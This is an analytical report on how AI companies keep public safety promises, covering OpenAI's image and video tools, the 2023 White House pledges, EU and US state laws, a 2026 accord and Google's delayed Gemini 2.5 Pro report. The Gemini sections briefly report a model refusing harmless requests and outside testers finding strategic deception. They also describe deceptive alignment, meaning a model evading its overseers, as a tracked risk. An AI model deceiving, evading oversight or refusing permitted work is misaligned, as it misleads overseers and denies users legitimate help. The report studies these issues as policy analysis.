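During the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI also changed what the system drew when a caption such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This ratio means little without the underlying percentages, since it would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, researchers experimenting with the system noticed that it seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts.

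OpenAI described this kind of rewriting openly with DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expanded a user's caption before passing it to the image generator, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make its descriptions of people more varied. The results were sometimes silly, as when a request for tiny potato kings in one early test came back with a middle-aged Filipino man among the potato citizens.

OpenAI scored six versions of the system on how well the rewritten captions matched the behaviour it wanted. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the tuned one 64.0. A second round of rewriting, by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Customers therefore got about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI had shown was possible. OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other,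 so a user can't work out from them how often to expect a stereotyped picture.

The most thorough test came with GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. OpenAI gave it and DALL·E 3 short prompts, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and ran each prompt 20 times. These are the results for pictures of one person:

| Result | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing men | 86% | 79% |
| Images showing white people | 90% | 67% |
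| Images showing light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o did better on every line, but it still drew the same gender all 20 times for more than half of the prompts. OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly images divide between groups. It runs from 0, when every image belongs to one group, to 1, when the groups are equal. For two groups, if $p$ is the share of images showing men, the formula is:

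$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A split of 79% to 21% gives an entropy of 0.74, yet OpenAI reported only 0.27 for GPT-4o, which matches a split of roughly 95% to 5%. Most likely, OpenAI averaged the entropies of individual prompts, and most prompts leaned heavily towards one gender. Someone who keeps asking for pictures of a doctor would notice that lean much more than the overall split.

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, young and female, and said its early trial had confirmed this. But in 2025 it reported that the same model drew men 86% of the time. OpenAI had tuned the system in between, which may explain some of the difference. The prompts also differed, since the trial images came from users' own requests and the later figure came from a set of test prompts. A developer that relies on a single set of prompts could therefore correct the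 wrong bias.

OpenAI said in the GPT-4o addendum that it would work on bias "in the coming months". On gender, it named entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results as its key measures of progress. This promise was much better than the 2021 one because anyone could look for the next set of numbers. OpenAI has not reported either measure in the cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or 2.5, though it may still track them internally.

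Those newer cards mostly cover breaches of OpenAI's content policy and the dangers listed in its safety framework, which has no category for bias. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures such as infographics about making toxins. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice, so OpenAI added the protections it uses for models with high biological capability.

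### Jobs and longer-term ethics

*DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article by Year 2049, reports that the DALL·E 2 document lists employment as a risk under the heading "Economic". Aditya Ramesh, one of DALL·E's creators, acknowledged to The Next Web that many creative jobs could change. He compared the system to photo-editing software, which he said had allowed more people to enter photography. An economist could test whether image generators also bring more people into creative work and how they affect pay, since more entrants may lower what each person earns.

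None of OpenAI's later documents has a section on employment. The closest they come is a rule about artists' styles, which OpenAI said was a response to concerns among creative people. DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o's image generator refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and Sora rewrote such requests. The rule helps an illustrator whose name a user types, but not one who loses a commission because the client typed "watercolour of a fox" instead.

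Before it released Sora, OpenAI had a good opportunity to ask early users how the product might affect their jobs. Over nine months, more than 300 of them in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, and OpenAI used their feedback to improve the product. For example, artists said a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying customers download videos without one. OpenAI also wrote that it expected filmmakers and studios to make Sora a crucial part of how they develop their projects. That expectation gave it reason to ask these artists how Sora might affect their income, but Sora's system card contains no such findings.

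Longer-term ethics is harder to trace, because OpenAI never specified which challenges it meant. In the DALL·E 2 document, it warned that such models could affect how people judge whether images are authentic. It also acknowledged, in a passage quoted in the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in similar technology. In 2023 it discussed how idealised bodies affect the way people see themselves, and promised "increasingly close attention" to whether image models fit human values. The Sora card has a heading on "ethical alignment", but the text beneath it is about compliance with OpenAI's own policies.

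OpenAI has put more effort into tools that show where an image came from. It attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of origin, to its images, and in September 2026 it said it was adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These tools can help someone check a particular picture, but they can't show whether people now trust genuine photographs less. OpenAI reported no test of that in any of these documents.

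### From a small preview to a social app

OpenAI began a small preview of DALL·E 2 in April 2022. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems and users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or shared images as possible policy violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That means fewer than 1,500 images were flagged and at most about 450 were confirmed as violations.

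OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It asked them not to share realistic images that included faces while it worked on the model's biases, so research on bias temporarily affected the terms of release. The beta release followed in July.

OpenAI also gave Sora to a small group first, then put it on sale in December 2024 to adults only. It released Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025, with a TikTok-like app that teenagers could use under extra restrictions. Users could scan their faces to create a "cameo", a likeness they could let other people put in videos. OpenAI said in the system card that it would block videos of public figures and of other real people who had not consented.

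Users found ways around the block. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* recounts that deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams appeared, and that both men's daughters publicly asked people to stop. Users also made videos of Mario, Pikachu and other copyrighted characters. Hollywood Life's *Why Is Sora Shutting Down?* describes panic in the film industry over OpenAI's policy of including copyrighted works unless their owners objected. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on fake videos of public figures only after protests from families' estates and an actors' union.

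The published tests for Sora 2 gave little warning of this. OpenAI listed six results, covering sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, and its safeguards blocked at least 95% of the unsafe material in each. None measured how often a user could get a video of a public figure, although likenesses were the product's main attraction. OpenAI had published a test of this kind for DALL·E 3 in 2023, in which it tried 500 prompts asking for public figures and found none in the resulting images.

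Downloads of the app peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February. The company Cameo won a legal dispute over the name of the likeness feature. Disney had offered a $1 billion investment and a licence for its characters, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, apparently before any money changed hands.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI Plans To Launch Its Sora Video Tool in ChatGPT* had relayed a report that the company would add Sora to ChatGPT and keep the app. The product ended on 26 April, according to a notice that OpenAI added to *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI gave no reason at first. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sora used too much computing power, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes wider cuts to "side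 projects" that needed a lot of server capacity. On these accounts, OpenAI closed Sora because of the computing power it needed, not because of any study of its social effects.

In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks to pass Sora to a start-up that makes AI tools for film production, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head of research Bill Peebles, and a former finance chief of Dropbox. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

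### Did OpenAI keep the promise?

The case that OpenAI kept its promise rests on how little it promised. It said it planned to analyse three subjects, but not that each analysis would appear in a system card or concern a particular product. On bias, it published tests of two image generators and changed its training data and prompts in response. On jobs, its researchers co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs* in 2023. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, had also worked on the original DALL·E and was named first on the DALL·E 2 risk document. The paper is about language models, but DALL·E was itself a version of GPT-3, so a generous reader could count them as "models like DALL·E". OpenAI has also published research on how people use ChatGPT at work.

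This defence works fairly well for bias, but only up to March 2025, and with one large gap. OpenAI acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 card that it had studied the images as the model generated them and had not explored how people used them. So it could count the men among pictures of doctors without examining what happened when a school or a newspaper published those pictures.

The defence is much weaker for jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* is about language models. It doesn't measure how image and video generators have affected illustrators, photographers or film crews, the professions a reader of the 2021 post would have had in mind. Outside economists can study such effects too, but they don't have OpenAI's records of what customers have asked DALL·E 2 to make since 2022.

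OpenAI has therefore kept much of its promise to study bias, but it has not kept its promise to study jobs as most readers would have understood it. Its promise on longer-term ethics was too vague to judge. If Sora returns as a film production tool, a different company will sell it to some of the professions OpenAI said it would study, and that company has not promised to study them.

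## The 2023 White House pledges and the laws that followed

OpenAI worded its DALL·E promise itself and could decide for itself whether it had done enough to keep that promise. In 2023 the American government gave promises of this kind a common wording. President Biden and Vice President Harris called the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting in May, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

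### The eight pledges

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies undertook to:

1. have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
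4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures;
6. publicly report what their models can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate or inappropriate, and societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

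In the sixth pledge, companies promise to make limitation statements. For every significant new public release the pledge covers, a company must publish a report on its safety tests, the results of adversarial testing, societal risks, and any significant limits on performance that affect how people should use the model. The pledge is fairly precise about what companies must publish and what it must cover. But it sets no deadline, so Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing the model's safety report and still claim that the report was coming.

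The seventh pledge is much weaker. Its heading is about research on societal risks, but in the text underneath, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing AI safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks. The pledge specifies no date, product or budget, and no release depends on it. It also leaves out employment. Workers appear only in the eighth pledge, which is about training them "to prosper from the benefits of AI". A company could keep that promise by running a free course, without studying how many people its products had put out of work.

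In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded new systems that only equalled GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to publish a report. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the same company's previous best.

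The government also did not set up a way to check on the signatories. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, academic researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words, and wrote a criterion for each. They searched for evidence in the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the others.

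The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These scores don't show how well the pledges worked, because the study has no scores from before the pledges to compare them with. The companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier signers' business practices already fitted the pledges better. A company that published long safety reports before 2023 would score well even if signing had changed nothing.

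Companies also received points for pledges that didn't apply to them. Eight got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because their main models don't produce any. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points this way. Palantir received all three points for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. This seems to explain why the study gives two averages for that pledge, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. Removing Palantir's points lowers the average from 23% to 17%. The pledge had the lowest average either way, although companies have some reason not to disclose how they guard their weights.

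### Why OpenAI failed on limitations

The sixth pledge accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. Counting up the published scores gives these totals:

| What the company had to report | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

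Every company reported what its model could do, information it also uses to sell the model, but fewer than half reported on societal risks.

Apple, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI failed the criterion on limitations. To pass, a company had to document limits specific to its own model or system rather than limits of AI in general. Apple had discussed a weakness of using language models as graders, not a limit of its own models. Scale AI had described the limits of other developers' models but not of its own tools, and the researchers found nothing from Palantir.

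OpenAI's failing score is harder to justify. The researchers assessed its reasoning model, o1, and wrote that the system card covered several safety challenges but gave no "comprehensive description of the model limitations". The criterion in their appendix doesn't require one. Google passed with a short section at the end of its Gemini report, and Cohere because its model card listed the languages its model supported.

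A better argument for failing OpenAI is that the pledge covers limits on performance, meaning tasks the model does badly, while the o1 card mostly covered dangerous behaviour and what the tests could not establish. A long discussion of biological weapons would be little help to a customer deciding whether to use o1 for bookkeeping. But a list of supported languages would not help that customer much either. The score of 12 out of 16 therefore means that twelve companies had published something specific about their models' limits, though a few of those statements gave very little information.

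The scores for societal risks have a similar problem. Meta got no point because its card for Llama 3.3 covered cyberattacks, child safety and weapons but not fairness or bias. OpenAI got the point, and the researchers' written reason mentions weapons risks and effects on different industries and occupations. OpenAI probably deserved it anyway, because the o1 card also included a test for bias. But it would be hard to tell from the written reasons alone why the two companies got different scores.

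### Research that earned a point

For the seventh pledge, the researchers checked whether each company empowered its trust and safety team, advanced AI safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. Twelve companies met the criterion for safety research, eleven for protecting children and ten for privacy. Only Google and Inflection met the criterion for trust and safety teams. The companies' average score for the whole pledge was 55%.

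The pledge's heading mentions bias and discrimination, but none of the four indicators measures research on either, so a company could do such research and score nothing for it. Adobe had published research on fairness in language models but got no point for safety research, because the researchers did not count fairness as safety. OpenAI got that point for its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities.

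I don't think this is mainly the researchers' fault. They built the indicators from the sentence that states the companies' commitment, and that sentence no longer mentions bias. But this means OpenAI's 75% on this pledge is not evidence that it studied how its image generators affect illustrators or how ChatGPT affects clerks.

No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. The strict standard required a lasting programme that taught people about the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers read its description as covering only capabilities. They also rejected a series Microsoft had hosted with the comedian Trevor Noah, because it was a one-off. Anthropic had consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles its model should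 follow, but this gathered their views rather than teaching them about AI. The result is therefore less damning than it sounds, though it is still odd that 16 companies with large publicity budgets left this gap.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the vagueness of the pledges weakens their evidence. Nobody had defined what it means to "protect children", so they gave a company credit for any constructive step, even if it also did something that worked against that goal. Meta earned the point by working with child-protection groups, although the researchers thought that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They questioned whether commitments this general mean anything.

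The other is unpublished work. The companies promised to publish their evidence only in the sixth pledge, so a company that scored zero on another pledge may have done the work and kept it private. A company that scored zero on the sixth pledge has broken it, unless the researchers missed the document or the model was outside the pledge's scope. Scope matters because the researchers scored each company's flagship model, whether or not it was powerful enough for the pledge to cover. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that few people would have called the most powerful in the world.

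Companies also judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have met the pledge on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers wanted companies to share something that was not already public. They had a better opinion of an Anthropic page that lists each of the company's commitments next to what it has done about it. They recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, fit the type of company that signs them, and require public reports, for example after six months.

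### From Washington to Seoul

Of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, nine had also signed the White House pledges. The others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, so making such pledges was no longer a purely American idea. Wang and colleagues summarise the aims of the Seoul commitments as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency to outsiders.

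The Seoul text repeated the sixth and seventh pledges almost word for word, in a list of existing good practices that the companies said they would follow. The main new promise was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Unlike the two older pledges, this one called for a specific document by a deadline and could affect whether a model was released.

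Safety frameworks contain little about discrimination or jobs partly because companies mostly delivered what could be checked. Governments asked for something checkable on severe risks but left societal research in a general list.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a binding duty similar to part of the sixth pledge. A company that develops a general-purpose model must give the businesses that build on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including the model's known or estimated energy use. For the most powerful models, this documentation must explain how the developer looked for limitations. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

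These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Most of the information goes to regulators and business customers, and these provisions don't give people who use a chatbot at home the right to see the description of its limits.

Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must fully assess other risks, such as discrimination, only if they identify them as systemic in their own review. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

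The European rules come closer to addressing societal effects than the American ones do, because a company has to at least consider whether its model could damage rights or democracy on a large scale. But it does this around the time of release, and neither the Act nor the code obliges a developer to publish a later study of what its model did to wages.

American states have moved faster than Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. A developer must publish a report by the day it releases such a model, whereas the sixth pledge set no deadline. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise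 their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them.

SB 53 does not require a general list of what the model does badly. It also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a few listed routes such as help with a biological weapon. The definition would not cover a biased hiring program, even if it rejected a million qualified women.

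California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A developer's promise in its framework to test whether a model could help someone make bioweapons now has some legal force in California. The law gives no similar force to a promise in a blog post to study how AI affects illustrators.

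New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws focus on severe harm. Under the New York law, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

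### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. All of the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges.

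The accord is only a page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

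These four commitments include neither statements of AI systems' limitations nor research on the systems' effects on society. They also do not cover fairness, bias, privacy or employment. They cover capabilities only as something a company monitors internally. The reports go to a board committee, and none of the commitments requires anyone to publish them.

| Document | Limits of the model | Effects on society |
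|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Public report on significant limits | Public discussion of fairness and bias, and a general promise of research |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Public reporting, in a list of good practices | Research, in the same list; frameworks cover severe risks |
| EU AI Act and code | Information for regulators and business customers | Assessment of large-scale harm to rights and society, for the most powerful models |
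| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions, but no general list of limits | Catastrophic risks only |
| White House accord, 2026 | None in the four commitments | None in the four commitments |

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in one respect, because those left open who would audit the companies and now each company has promised to bring in an outside auditor. Good auditors may catch failures that a company would never put in its own system card. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could hire auditors with very different standards and both truthfully claim to have passed.

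Its narrow subject is also understandable. After a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, a promise to stop models from hacking was more urgent than one to study wages. The five companies that signed both documents did not cancel their 2023 promises by doing so. But if the government mentions only some promises, companies have less reason to spend money on the others.

### Who can punish a broken promise

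By December 2026, a company that ignored these rules could face penalties in some places. California's attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, and a watchdog has alleged that OpenAI broke it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's main duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, so failing to publish a report in 2026 would not violate them.

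The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the 2026 accord, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. In principle the same reasoning could apply to the voluntary 2023 pledges, since those were public too. But the commission would have to show that a company had broken its promise, which is hard if the promise is to have "robust" controls or to "prioritize" research. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. The reasoning also would not apply to a new developer that never signed.

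Some of what companies now tell the government may never reach the public. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials can examine frontier models before release. In September the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked him, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the framework behind the system, and objected to a confidential process. There are decent reasons to keep details of a cyberweapon secret, but it is much harder to justify secrecy about the rules of the review. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether companies must disclose their models' limits.

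On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The assignment is vague about its subject, but it has a named team and a deadline, unlike the companies' pledge to research societal risks.

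## Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before its safety report

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable Gemini language model, without a safety report, despite its White House pledge to report on major new models. It published a short model card about three weeks later, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities after that. Google denied breaking any promise and said a fuller report would come once the model was no longer a preview, but the public was already using the model.

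### Three weeks without a card

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The announcement did not mention safety, according to *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

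A week later, Google still had not published a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government, to the G7 countries and at the Seoul summit. Fortune had also asked whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's spokesperson did not answer, although the company had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

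Google DeepMind's seven-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April. Google wrote that the model might invent facts and have trouble with causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. It presented these as general limits of such models, so a customer learned little about Gemini in particular. Google was more specific about the model's behaviour, reporting that it sometimes refused harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy".

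In automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts and 4.2 points on prompts with images. Google did not publish the rates themselves.

The April card gives no results from tests for dangerous abilities, although Google said it had run such tests before release. The card also reports no test for bias and contains nothing about employment. On energy, Google wrote only that its efficient chips fitted its commitment to operate sustainably. Google promised separate reports on dangerous abilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

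Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding results until it released the model to all its users. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

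### The results Google added

The missing results came from tests under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, was in force when the model came out. It set what Google calls critical capability levels (its capability thresholds) in four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
- deceptive alignment, the danger that a model could evade the people overseeing it.

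Google also sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore does not run every test on every model.

By 9 May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had grown to 17 pages, and most of the new pages covered these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but it had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. The critical level for cyberattacks was the ability to cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more. In one set of challenges, the model solved 4 of the 12 that Google rated as hard for an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it began preparing to test more often and to speed up its work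 on safeguards.

People had been using the model for at least three weeks before they could read this warning. It is unclear when Google knew. In April, Google listed its framework tests among evaluations done "prior to release". In the May version, it dropped that phrase and described the framework tests separately. It also said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. These changes fit Bankston's suspicion that Google released the model before finishing its tests, but they do not prove it.

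The longer card also showed how provisional some of the findings were. Google had no dedicated test of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It inferred that the answer was "likely no" from a related test, which compared the model's work on research tasks with human work. A table gives the model's average score on that test as 0.73, measured against a good human solution, while the text puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the table but apparently forgot to update the text.

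Google had also improved its content tests, and the results for the March model changed. Its advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on prompts with images and grew from 3.6 to 7.0 on text.

The May model card no longer contained the promise of regular reports on dangerous abilities. Google did publish the technical report it had promised on the whole model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which is dated 17 June, about twelve weeks after the release.

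### How public was the "experimental" version?

Google titled the April card "Preview". In May it renamed the March model "Experimental", saying it wanted to distinguish that model from a newer version released on 6 May. The April card's table of scores had already used the word "Experimental", so Google did not invent the label in May as an excuse.

One can reasonably argue for treating such versions differently. They change quickly, so a long report on the March model would have been partly out of date by May. A warning that a model is unfinished may also make people more careful.

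But access went beyond a closed trial. Kahn and Nolan reported that people could use the model, with some limits, through two Google products, AI Studio and Google Labs, and that Google was making it widely available to American college students. Google gave no number of users in either card, so the cards don't show how many people had access before 16 April. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) later allowed the company to skip a full assessment before some low-risk releases, such as a release to "a small number of trusted testers". A model that anyone could open in AI Studio would not fit that example.

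The "experimental" label can also delay a model card indefinitely. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public list, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote stating that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

The dispute continued in August 2025, when British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. This answered part of the question Fortune had asked in April, but the complaint was about when Google published its findings.

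### Other late and missing reports in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. It called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since it did publish a report on the stronger o3. But a business that builds on GPT-4.1 needs to know how that model fails, which o3's report doesn't cover.

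Earlier that year, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, its tool for investigating a question online, weeks before publishing the system card. As with Gemini, early users had to do without the information it contained.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 soon after releasing the model in April, but the card contained very little information. Kahn and Nolan described it as similar to Google's in length and detail, and safety experts criticized it too.

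### Google's record since Gemini 3

Google has been much more punctual with its later models, although the amount of new information in the documents varies.

| Model | Release | First card | Length | Tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 7 pages, later 17 | No results at first |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | 8 pages, plus a 25-page report | Summary in the card, details in the report |
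| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | May 2026 | 7 pages | Mostly relied on results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes task failures even more briefly than the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It mentions hallucinations and occasional slowness, and names jailbreaks and a possible decline in quality over long conversations as the main risks.

Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was much more informative than the eight-page card. It disclosed that outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", which the card does not mention. Google's own experts thought users might occasionally encounter this behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at evading oversight.

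Google had revised its framework two months earlier, which makes some results hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower and more powerful variant, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the old version, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one. Google said the revised test was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Google may well be right about the test, but a reader can't tell how much of the better result came from the model and how much from the new definition.

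In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added "tracked" capability levels for significant risks that fall short of the most severe. It also made full reassessments less likely. In November, Google had written that it would reassess a new version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, Google does so only if it also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but criticizes its thin section on governance and its reliance on Google's own judgement.

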